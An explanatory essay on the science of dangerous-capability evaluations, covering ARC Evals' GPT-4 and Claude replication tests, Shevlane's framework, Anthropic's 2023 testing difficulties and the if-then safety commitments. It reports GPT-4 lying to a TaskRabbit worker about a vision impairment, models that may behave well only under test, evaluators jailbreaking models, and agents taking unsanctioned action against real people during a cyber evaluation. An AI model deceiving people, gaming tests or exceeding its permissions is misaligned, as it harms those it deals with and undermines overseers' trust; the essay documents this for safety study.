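# AI safety organizations' case for a science of dangerous-capability evaluations

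## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and who called for better ones

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm or help someone cause it, for example by breaking into a power company's network or making a biological weapon. Most of the models tested are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce more text, and can also run code or browse the web when connected to the necessary software. Their abilities emerge during training, some of them unforeseen, so the usual way to find out what a new model can do is to give it tasks and observe the results. AI companies test their own models, and a few outside groups and government institutes run further tests. The results inform a company's decisions about whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it.

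In 2023 and 2024, several of the people who ran dangerous-capability evaluations argued publicly that the tests were too immature for the decisions that depended on them. Their argument is easier to follow with one test described from start to finish.

### A test from prompt to pass mark

As a harmless example, suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can repair a server. She rents a machine, puts a web page on it, and then breaks the page by writing a wrong number into a settings file and stopping the program that serves the page. In her prompt, she tells the model that the page no longer loads and asks it to find the fault, fix it, make sure the page still loads after a restart, and write "done" at the end. She also describes the one tool the model can use, a command line on the broken machine.

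A language model only produces text, so a program called a scaffold carries out the commands it writes. The scaffold extracts the command from the model's reply, runs it on the server, adds the output to the conversation and prompts the model for the next step. The model and scaffold together make an agent. This agent gets at most forty commands. When it writes "done" or runs out, a script restarts the machine, requests the page, and records a 1 if the right page comes back and a 0 if not. Because the same model can respond differently to the same prompt, the evaluator repeats the test ten times from the same broken state. She decided beforehand that at least six successes in ten would count as being able to repair the server.

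The number of attempts a model is allowed can greatly change its score. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for that model, reports a score of 95% on a set of research coding interview questions under pass@100, which counts a question as solved if at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds. On SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems, it reports 19% under pass@1, which allows a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a model that fails each question 97 times in 100 would still score about 95% under pass@100. The right rule depends on the danger. Someone who can check every attempt and retry without penalty needs only one success in a hundred, but an intruder whose first mistake ruins the attack needs a high pass@1.

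### What a pass or a fail means

The server test measures capability, because the prompt asks for the repair outright and the test is whether the agent manages it. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do. For example, the evaluator might leave a file in the agent's path with the password to a neighbouring machine, though the repair does not require it, to see whether the agent uses the password unasked. Ten runs with one prompt would give little evidence about this tendency, because it may change with the situation. Apollo Research, a London testing group, made a similar distinction in a comment to the US standards agency NIST in early 2024, defining capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as how likely a capability is to appear across different settings. An evaluator measuring capability should push the model as hard as she can, but the same pushing would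 spoil a measurement of what the model does of its own accord.

A pass is also stronger evidence than a failure. If the agent repairs the server once by fair means, it can repair such a server, and later failures do not change that. But an agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail ten times in a row about one time in nine. A bigger worry is that a clumsy prompt or a missing tool could hide the ability in every run. Apollo Research reminded NIST that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Taken literally, that is a little too strong, because a failure is some evidence that the ability is absent. That evidence is stronger the more likely the test was to detect the ability if it were there, but that likelihood is hard to estimate.

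One way around the difficulty is to test the agent on a task easier than the dangerous one, which is called a rule-out evaluation. A program must be able to recover from faults to survive by itself on the internet, so an agent that really cannot repair the server cannot survive there either. Passing the test does not show that an agent is dangerous, but it removes the evaluator's reason for thinking it safe.

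### The groups

Much of the early work came from ARC Evals, a small team that former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes ran inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Paul Christiano, who headed ARC, advised it. The team partnered with OpenAI and with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In December 2023 it left ARC and became an independent non-profit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR's list of published evaluations runs from "GPT-4 and Claude" in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it model access and free usage.

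Apollo Research (2023) announced its launch that May with a narrower concern, deception, by which it meant models that seem to pursue what their developers want but do not. It planned to act as an outside auditor for the leading developers. Anthropic had its own models to test, and in October 2023 it published an account of how hard the testing had proved. At Google DeepMind, Toby Shevlane led the paper that gave the field its first general framework, and his colleague Mary Phuong led work on a manipulation test in which a model must get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

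The people calling for better tests were a small, connected group. Shevlane's 20 co-authors included Christiano and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the case for better tests came partly from the companies whose models would be tested.

### The tests of GPT-4 and Claude

In early 2023 OpenAI gave ARC Evals access to several versions of GPT-4 before release. The team tested for autonomous replication, meaning whether the model, running on a cloud server, could obtain money and computing power and use them to make more copies of itself. The system card at the end of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the set-up. ARC put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The team then investigated whether this program, starting with a little money and an account for calling a language model, could earn more, copy itself and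 make itself harder to stop. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, making sensible high-level plans, hiding traces on the current server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

According to ARC Evals, the researchers ran a step the model proposed if it was safe and legal, and otherwise simulated the outcome. For instance, when the model wrote an email to a target, a researcher received it and replied as the target. When the model got stuck, the researchers adjusted the prompt slightly to see whether that was enough to get it through.

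ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself. According to the 2026 paper *AI Finds A Way*, this was because the model made things up and its complex plans failed during execution. The public, however, remembered an exchange on TaskRabbit. The model messaged a worker there for help with a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and he supplied the solution.

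*AI Finds A Way* recounts that the researchers provided the TaskRabbit credentials and explicitly suggested hiring someone. TIME later described the AI as hiring the worker and presented the episode as proof that GPT-4 "can purposely deceive people". The episode does show that GPT-4 was capable, with human help, of producing a lie that worked on a real person. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 is inclined to deceive, because people had arranged nearly everything that led up to the lie.

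The reassuring half of the result was weaker still, as OpenAI acknowledged. ARC had not tested the version that went on sale, which had a longer context (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) and was better at solving problems, both relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. ARC also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task). The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists testing the final version and fine-tuning as work that ARC would need to do before anyone could reliably judge the released model, and OpenAI released it before that work was done. ARC Evals wrote on its website that it had not yet completed what it would consider an authoritative evaluation of any model. The tests therefore showed only that these versions, with this scaffold and this much effort, did not get far.

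ARC Evals tested Claude as well, and a fuller report followed later that year. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks related to replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers did not treat this result as an upper limit on the risk, and thought that fine-tuning the same models might produce considerably better agents. ARC Evals called the work a pilot study.

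Limited access to models is still a problem for evaluators. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that evaluators sometimes get days to test a model when they used to get weeks, and that they often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limits.

### Shevlane's framework

Two months after the GPT-4 tests, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) set out the purpose of such testing in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. By extreme risks they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable disruption of the social and political order. They wanted developers to find out how capable a model is of causing such harm and how strong its propensity is to do so. They called the propensity tests "alignment evaluations".

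They list nine dangerous capabilities and do not claim that the list is complete. Most are useful for attacking or influencing others: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, and acquiring weapons. Two more are long-horizon planning and AI development, which means building new AI systems or making the people who build them much more productive. Another is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is in training, under test or in use. The last, self-proliferation, is close to what ARC Evals had been testing for, but also includes breaking out of the system that holds the model. A model does not need every skill that a plan requires, since a user can supply some and hired workers others, as the TaskRabbit worker did on a small scale.

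Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. To release such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance from alignment evaluations that the model will behave well. But they expected comprehensive alignment evaluations to be the hardest kind to build, because a model that behaves well in one setting may not in another. In practice, this means safety decisions depend mostly on the capability tests. A developer who can show that a model is unable to cause extreme harm has much less to prove about how it would behave, but one who wrongly believes this may skip the safeguards altogether.

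Under the proposal, developers would start evaluating a model well before release. Before a large training run, they would test smaller or earlier models to try to forecast what the new one will be able to do, and they would test again at intervals during the run. A worrying result should be grounds for delaying or pausing the run. The developer could then study the cause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. Before release, the results would go into a risk assessment that may lead the company to hold the model back or restrict its use. Release should be gradual, with further tests afterwards, because users find new ways to use a model and developers keep adding tools. Outside researchers and independent auditors would run tests as well as the company's own staff, and regulation might set a minimum time for this testing.

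They acknowledged that evaluations have limits. Harm depends on things outside the model, such as tools that do not exist yet and how well society can defend itself. Nobody can foresee every route to a catastrophe. Models can also have abilities that nobody has noticed. GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step made it markedly better. A model aware of its situation might behave well only while being tested. Some abilities appear only at larger scale, which undermines forecasts from small models, and there were few outside auditors. They also feared that people would trust the results too much, and warned that developers could make things worse by training models to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen had built cars that ran clean only in the emissions laboratory. They concluded that evaluation was necessary but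 not sufficient.

### The complaints

Over the following year the same weaknesses came up repeatedly, in Anthropic's October post, in Apollo's January 2024 call for a science of evaluations, and in policy papers. By March 2024 they had reached the general press, where TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* described the tests as "far from ready". They mattered more by then, because developers had begun to promise particular safeguards if a test found a particular capability. The main ones were these:

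- Elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, was weak. ARC Evals had not yet fine-tuned the models it tested to address their weaknesses.
- Coverage was thin. The same team wrote that it would have to watch for a wider range of dangers, and of threat models (step-by-step accounts of how a harm could come about), than it did.
- False negatives, results that say a capability is absent when it is present, were hard to detect. Apollo Research pointed out that an evaluator who finds nothing may have an incapable model or a flawed experiment.
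- It was often unclear what a test measured, a problem that psychologists call construct validity. Apollo's example was violent language, which usually carries negative sentiment, so that a careless test for the one picks up the other.
- Results did not repeat well. Apollo warned that the exact wording of a prompt could have a surprisingly large effect on the outcome, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper, counted standard methods that work across models among the features that evaluations lacked.
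- No theory linked scores to risk. Apollo did not know how much a result on persuasion revealed about a close relative such as deception, let alone how either translated into harm outside the laboratory.

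## What Anthropic learned from running evaluations in 2023

By the autumn of 2023, Anthropic had run many kinds of tests on its Claude models and had let outsiders run others. That October, four of its staff, Deep Ganguli, Nicholas Schiefer, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, described the difficulties they had met in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023). It covers six kinds of evaluation. They ranked multiple-choice questions as the least challenging and an outside team's search for dangerous capabilities as the most. They wrote it for people designing rules or institutions that would depend on evaluations, who might not know how hard it is to build a reliable one.

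### Multiple-choice questions

In a multiple-choice test, a script checks the model's answers against a key and calculates the share that are right. One of the most popular was MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), whose questions come from 57 fields including mathematics, history and law. Anthropic found that relabelling the options from (A) to (1) or [A], or adding a space between the option and the answer, could change a model's accuracy by about 5%. If that means five percentage points, a model that scores 70% in one layout might score 65% or 75% in another. A three-point lead over another model is then poor evidence of greater knowledge unless both were tested with the same layout, and even then the layout may suit one of them better.

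Developers also ran the test in different ways. Some put sample questions and answers in the prompt or had the model reason in writing before answering, both of which can raise scores. The questions had circulated so widely that a model might have seen them in training, which could also raise its score. Some questions had the wrong answer marked in the key, or had no right answer.

Anthropic also used the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) to test whether Claude relied on stereotypes across nine social dimensions, such as age and religion. Eight people had built BBQ over six months, putting in about two person-years of work. Anthropic's staff could not find a working open-source version, so one of the company's best engineers spent an uninterrupted week writing and testing one. The staff worked with BBQ and several similar tests for months before they were convinced that BBQ measured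 bias well.

Much of the difficulty lay in the bias score, which runs from −1, when the model strongly favours answers that contradict the stereotype, to 1, when it strongly favours stereotyped answers. A score of 0 means that it favours neither. A question might describe an old man and a young man trying to order a taxi through a phone app, and ask which of them could not work the app. If the passage does not contain the answer, the right response is that nobody can tell. For questions of this kind, the score is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number that contradict the stereotype, divided by the number of questions. A model that picks the old man 70 times in 100 and the young man 30 times scores (70 − 30)/100 = 0.4.

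Some of Anthropic's models scored 0, and the staff took this as progress. When they shared the result inside the company, a colleague who had been one of BBQ's main developers asked whether they had checked that the models were answering the questions. The models were not answering them. This can't be seen from the score, because a model that never names either man scores (0 − 0)/100 = 0, the same as a model that names each of them 50 times.

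Declining to choose is correct when the passage does not give the answer, so a good control uses questions whose passage does. For instance, the passage might add that the young man had never used the app before and kept pressing the wrong button. A model that reads the passage will get most of these questions right, while a model that produces nothing usable will get none right. The check takes little effort, but the people running the test did not think of it until someone who had built the test asked.

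The same mistake is possible wherever doing nothing earns a good score, including on every dangerous-capability test, where a low score is the reassuring one. An agent that scores zero on a hacking task may lack the skill, but it may also have refused or had a broken command line. Chemists guard against this kind of error by running the same procedure on a sample known to contain the substance. Evaluators can likewise include a task they know the model can do, and they can also remove the other explanations directly. In the ARC Evals study of replication, Kinniment and colleagues removed refusals so that they would not be recorded as a lack of ability. When a model declined a step, an overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue. In one run of a phishing task, the overseer did this ten times, for about 6% of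 the agent's actions.

### Test suites from outside

BIG-bench is a collection of 204 tests from more than 450 authors, on subjects from science to social reasoning. Anthropic found it harder to install than the bias test BBQ, and running all 204 tests in a reasonable time would have required rewriting the software to suit the company's machines. The staff also found bugs. After finding one in BBQ-lite, a variant of BBQ, they realised they would have to implement BBQ themselves. To learn which BIG-bench tests mattered most, they would have had to run every one, check the results and analyse them at length. They dropped BIG-bench after the trial. A reduced set of 23 hard tasks came out four months after the original, too late to help them.

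Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, or HELM, spared Anthropic most of that work. Experts chose the tests and the Stanford team ran them, so Anthropic only had to provide access to Claude. But Anthropic had trained Claude on text laid out as a conversation between a human and an assistant, and Claude sometimes gave uncharacteristic responses to text in any other form. HELM's developers prompted every company's model the same way, without that layout, to keep the results consistent. Anthropic thought the resulting scores gave a misleading impression of Claude. The scores also sometimes took months to arrive because HELM was a volunteer effort.

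MMLU scores were hard to compare because companies ran the test differently. HELM's developers ran their tests the same way for every model, and the resulting scores misrepresented Claude. To find out what each model can do, an evaluator has to give each one a prompt that suits it and show that she tried about equally hard with all of them. This takes much more work than using a single prompt and is harder for an outsider to verify.

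### People and models as testers

Multiple-choice answers reveal little about how a model behaves in a long conversation. To test that, Anthropic relied mainly on crowdworkers hired through online platforms. Each worker talked with two models and chose the more helpful or more harmless response, and the company ranked its models by these choices. In the harmlessness tests, it encouraged workers to red team the models, which means attacking them to provoke bad output. Anthropic had to pay the platforms, build web interfaces, write careful instructions and analyse the data, and it risked exposing the workers to harmful text. The results varied with the worker's creativity, motivation and eye for flaws. A model can also look harmless by refusing to help with anything, a problem similar to the one with BBQ. Anthropic did not know what balance between helpfulness and harmlessness to aim for, or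 what score would show that a model had reached it.

Crowdworkers cannot judge whether instructions for a biological weapon would work, so Anthropic turned to specialists for dangers of that kind. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) describes more than 150 hours of work with leading biosecurity experts over six months. The experts began with threat models, which set out what information is dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurately and how often a model would have to supply it. They then questioned the model through a secure interface without the public version's monitoring and enforcement tools, and learned to jailbreak it, or get past its trained refusals. Anthropic estimated that any such subject needs at least 100 hours of close work with the model.

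The experts found that the model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level information, though not often in most areas. They also found that larger models did this better. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could give a bad actor some advantage over using the internet alone, and that this advantage was probably small at the time but growing fast. It withheld the details because it considered them too sensitive, so outsiders could not verify the conclusion.

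By October Anthropic was calling this kind of red teaming "more art than science". Each team probed in its own way, so nobody could properly compare results across models. Some of the work also needed people with security clearances, who might not be allowed to share their findings with the developer outside a classified setting. A company could then learn that its model had a problem without learning enough to fix it. The testing also carried a legal risk, because a model might output information that the law controls.

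Anthropic had also tried having models write the tests. Models could produce a new set of multiple-choice questions in minutes, where people needed days or months, and the company used such sets to screen for many kinds of troubling behaviour. People still had to check the questions, which brought back the cost and unevenness of human judgement. A model that makes things up or has social biases may also write those faults into the test. Anthropic saw a hopeful sign in Constitutional AI, its method of training Claude with a model in place of human red teamers, because people judged the resulting models more harmless than those that humans had red teamed. This result is evidence that models can help with training, but it does not show that a test written by a model measures what it should.

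### The audit and the missing expertise

The hardest case was the Alignment Research Center's replication test of Claude. Anthropic called the test an audit, but the ARC team considered it an informal pilot under a non-disclosure agreement, with no formal expectation that it would inform a release decision. Anthropic had expected the collaboration to be straightforward, but ended up providing full-time scientific and engineering help that it had to divert from its own evaluations.

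Auditors usually withhold their methods to protect a test, and ARC told Anthropic little about its own. Anthropic's staff realized only after reading the final report that they could have helped ARC find more of the behaviour it was looking for. Getting a model to perform near its limit is itself a research problem, and most of the people who were good at it worked for the AI companies.

A model's developer is best able to raise its score on a dangerous-capability evaluation, but would usually prefer a low one. Suppose an auditor plans to test whether Claude can install an open-source language model on a rented server, one of the twelve tasks in the ARC Evals study. If she describes the task to Anthropic in advance, its engineers can suggest a better prompt or notice a missing tool. But they could also train the next version to refuse such tasks, or tune it in some other way that changes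 the score without changing how dangerous the model is. If she keeps the task secret, she avoids this risk, but the model may then fail because she set up the test badly.

Anthropic proposed more collaboration, and evaluators have since tried several forms of it. In 2025 OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone could download and train further. OpenAI's own staff fine-tuned it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI explained that because this took so many resources, it asked outsiders to review the methods and results instead of repeating the work. METR (2025) was one of the reviewers and made 17 recommendations. This arrangement left the fine-tuning to people with the skill to do it, but it made the review less independent. OpenAI set guidelines for which recommendations were in scope, and a non-disclosure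 agreement required METR to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval.

Developers can also tell auditors more. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's own assessment. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used those models. A METR researcher also spent weeks working inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors its AI agents. An auditor with that much access no longer has to guess what the developer knows, but developers grant this access voluntarily.

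### What Anthropic asked of governments

Anthropic wanted governments to fund research into what makes an evaluation good, and into methods that others can repeat and use to compare models. It advised them to pay for one good evaluation rather than ten poor ones. It also recommended that they fund software that makes existing tests easy to install and run, and keep checking whether old tests are still useful, since a test that every model passes no longer tells them apart.

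The October post also called for more funding for NIST, as did Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*, a summary of its safety work for the British government. The post proposed a public leaderboard for AI safety, modelled on NIST's tests of commercial face recognition systems. Those tests had drawn attention to higher error rates for women and people of colour, which put pressure on vendors to improve. But a leaderboard would also reward companies for training towards its tests, and Anthropic had just complained that MMLU questions turn up in training data.

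Finally, Anthropic asked for a legal safe harbor so that companies working with governments and outside testers could test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers without legal repercussions. It might come with a protocol for sharing what they found.

### How much the post proves

The post is Anthropic's own account, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. Several of the post's requests would move the cost of testing from AI companies to the public, and the safe harbor would protect those companies. The post gives the 5% figure without naming the models tested or the number of runs. But most of the stories are unflattering to Anthropic, which is a reason to believe them, and anyone with access to a model can repeat the formatting experiment.

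The larger limitation is that most of the examples are ordinary benchmarks. Only the expert red teaming and the ARC tests were aimed at catastrophic harm, and the post gives few details about them. The implied argument is that if even a simple test goes wrong in these ways, a complicated one must be worse. This is convincing for missing controls and unsuitable prompts, which can spoil any test. It is less convincing for faulty answer keys, because a script can check whether an agent asked to repair a server has restored the page.

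Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) made the same complaint in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. They judged current evaluation practice insufficient, found that standard benchmarks had validity problems, and objected to ad hoc, case-by-case testing. Ganguli was a co-author, so the paper is not a wholly independent check, but the others included researchers from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Hugging Face and several universities.

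### What became easier, and what did not

The engineering has improved most. In May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, free software for writing and running evaluations. Evaluators can use it to write tests with several steps, run them on different models, score the results and keep a full log of what each model did. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, followed that November and had grown to more than 200 ready-made tests by June 2026. After trying Inspect for three months, Apollo Research gave up its own software because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR built its platform for large-scale testing on Inspect. An engineer who needs a common benchmark today is much more likely to find one that works than Anthropic's engineers were with BBQ.

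Teams that use Inspect still need somewhere safe to run model-written code, a way to control and record their use of outside models, and a lot of computing power. AISI observed in June 2026 that each team doing serious evaluation still built much of this from scratch, and it published a guide to its own systems to help. Shared software also would not have caught the BBQ mistake, since it would have computed the same zero. If a widely used test contains a bug, as BBQ-lite did, everyone who runs it gets the same wrong answer.

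It has become harder to provide safe places to test agents as they have grown more capable. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. In an update on its security that October, AISI listed changes it had made and work that remained.

From April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, red teamed Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. In that setting, the government's experts could use what they knew about weapons without first explaining it to the company.

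After a year of red teaming, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons development, at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts worrying conversations from harmless ones. Because Anthropic could not hand over users' conversations, it tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts, and the NNSA confirmed that the labels were right. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. In real conversations it did raise some, including when people discussed news from the Middle East. Anthropic said that bridging the gap between a security agency and a private company was harder than the technical work.

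The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. NIST's announcement of the new agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and developers often supply versions with few or no safeguards so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. The agreements are narrower than the safe harbor Anthropic had asked for, because they cover particular companies working with one government and give no legal protection to university laboratories or small non-profits.

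Evaluators also have not settled how much to publish. In February 2026, AISI recorded that government institutes from several countries had discussed reporting but left open what an evaluator should share. That July, AISI summarised a proposal from the Canadian institute that evaluators publish a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive material, such as successful jailbreaks and questions about weapons. Publishing that material could help an attacker and put the questions into the next model's training data.

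## What safety commitments require a test to show

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to act on test results in its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), a month before its staff described how hard AI models are to test. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents over the next eight months. All three companies made if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of capability, called a capability threshold, then stated safeguards will be in place. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays or stops.

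Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American rules for handling dangerous germs, and placed Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it could substantially raise the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or if it showed early signs of replicating itself. Either ability counted whether the model already had it or could gain it through further work costing less than 1% of its training.

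Anthropic's test for replication consists of five provisional tasks, such as building a fake copy of Anthropic's own service to steal customers' access keys, and writing a worm that spreads to poorly protected machines. Each task would take an expert roughly two to eight hours. The model gets ten attempts at a task and passes it with a single success, because Anthropic expected that a model succeeding one time in ten could easily be improved. If the model passes at least half the tasks, Anthropic must have level 3 security running before it continues training. That security should make criminals or terrorists unlikely to succeed in stealing the model's weights, and make stealing them expensive for a state.

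To pass at least half of the five tasks, a model must pass three. Suppose it passes two and fails the worm task only because the scaffold cuts off the list of machines on the network. The evaluator records two passes, so Anthropic continues training and keeps the weights under security meant to stop opportunistic thieves. Everyone has kept the commitment, even though the model has reached the threshold and lacks the safeguards it should trigger.

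Anthropic had a threshold for misuse but no finished test for it. It was still developing a biological weapons test with outside experts, and warned of disagreement about which threat models were right, which capabilities mattered and how large an increase in risk was meaningful.

### Thresholds, intervals and margins

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would rate each model before and after adding safeguards. It promised to release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards, and to continue developing only those that scored high or below.

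Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in May 2024. It defined seven "Critical Capability Levels", each the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main routes. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, xAI and Zhipu.ai agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish its own thresholds by early 2025, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below them.

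| Document | A threshold | When to test | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | "50% aggregate success rate" on the replication tasks | "every 4x jump in effective compute" and "every 3 months" | A "safety buffer" of 6x effective compute |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | High, cybersecurity: given a detailed strategy, the model completes cyber operations "without human intervention" | "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough" | No number, but OpenAI also acts on levels that it has "forecasted" |
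| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | "Capable of fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture" | "every 6x in effective compute" and "every 3 months of fine-tuning progress" | Tests should trigger before a model is "6x in effective compute or 3 months of fine-tuning away" |
| UK government, Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Severe risks that would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards | "as appropriate, before and during training" | No number, but companies monitor "how close a model or system is" |

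Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for the efficiency of the training method. Halving the computation while doubling the method's efficiency leaves effective compute unchanged.

The margins exist because developers test at intervals, and a model can cross a threshold between two tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at effective compute *D*. With a 6x buffer, the test should trigger at *D*/6. In the worst case, the developer tests a model just below that point and nothing triggers. Under Anthropic's policy, the next test comes after a 4x increase, at about two-thirds of *D*. Under Google DeepMind's policy, the next test may come after a 6x increase, at about *D*. Google DeepMind's margin therefore covers the gap between tests but leaves no room for error in either test.

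Both calculations assume that the test triggers where its designers intended. The developer knows how much computation it has used, but the test produces a score on a set of tasks, and someone has to decide which score corresponds to *D*/6. Anthropic chose 50% as a conservative mark by judgement rather than measurement. OpenAI described its levels as speculative, and its sample scorecard uses letters in place of numbers. In one sample result, security professionals using GPT find "<X% more bugs" than those without it.

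### Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on these ideas in 2023, made the general argument in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His example is a model that can guide someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model crosses the threshold, which he calls a tripwire, if its advice would give this person a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not release or even keep the model.

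People disagree sharply about whether such a model is close, but Karnofsky thought they could still agree on the commitment. Someone who expects the capability soon can expect strong safeguards soon. Someone who expects it in the distant future or never can expect little beyond running the tests, because the commitment requires nothing further for models below the tripwire. The commitment also lets developers work out which safeguards they will need and by when, and gives test designers a definite question to answer.

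The agreement depends on both sides trusting the test. The sceptic accepted the commitment because she thought harmless models would not trigger it, and the worried party accepted it because he thought dangerous ones would. If the test is poor, they will disagree again, this time about whether to trust its results.

To settle whether a model had reached the tripwire, Karnofsky wrote, researchers would have to ask people like his imagined user to make and release a real weapon, some with the model and some without, and compare how often they succeeded. Nobody can run this experiment. The tests in common use were rule-out evaluations, such as questions about chemistry and biology, which can show at most that a model is well short of the tripwire. Karnofsky therefore suggested that developers leave a buffer by applying the safeguards when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

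He was open about how much else the scheme needed:

- Evaluators need skill, time and resources to get a model's best performance.
- Someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, for example a red team that certifies them only after failing to get past them.
- Qualified outside auditors have to check that companies run the tests properly and read the results reasonably.
- Governments eventually have to back the commitments with regulation, and probably coordinate internationally, because he did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities.

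He sketched a timetable in which companies would experiment for a year or two, industry standards and outside audits would follow, and regulators would adopt whatever had worked. He conceded that dangerous capabilities might arrive before the commitments were ready for them. He also thought developers would probably never be able to rule out entirely that a model had crossed a tripwire, a problem they faced in 2025.

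### The cost of a wrong result

A false negative leaves a dangerous model without the safeguards that its developer promised. In Karnofsky's example, people who want to make a weapon could consult the model, and its weights would be easier to steal. The developer can add restrictions when it discovers the mistake but can't recover a stolen copy. Anthropic planned to stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious danger if it found that it had underestimated a model already on sale. It expected the 6x buffer to make withdrawing the model unnecessary in most cases.

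A false positive can delay a developer's training unnecessarily. Under the same policy, Anthropic would pause training if a model triggered the test before the next safeguards were ready. If it then found that the test had been too cautious, it would have to write new tests and amend the policy before resuming. False positives also hurt customers, because safeguards may slow innovation and make useful capabilities less widely available, as Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) acknowledged in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind's announcement of its policy.

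Apollo Research foresaw that a developer might dispute such a result in court. The developer's lawyers could ask whether a small change to the prompt would have changed the score, or whether the model had seen the answers in training. In 2024, an evaluator would often have struggled to reply.

A developer is also more likely to notice a false alarm than a missed capability. It has a strong reason to look for flaws in a test that made it pause training, but less reason after a reassuring result, when more checking could delay its schedule. Anthropic did ask for a person to read the records of failed replication tasks and work out why the model had failed. This would probably catch the broken scaffold in the worm example, but it might not reveal an ability that appears only with a better prompt or more fine-tuning.

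### METR's route from score to safeguard

In March 2024, METR published an example protocol for testing whether AI systems can carry out harmful projects on their own. METR wanted a test that a small team could run in about a month for a few million dollars. The protocol combines an AI agent's success rates on tasks of different lengths into a single score, the time horizon, measured in hours of skilled human work. Repairing a faulty Linux server is among the tasks that take 15 to 60 minutes. The longest tasks, at 64 to 256 hours, include finding a weakness in a network and writing a worm that takes it over.

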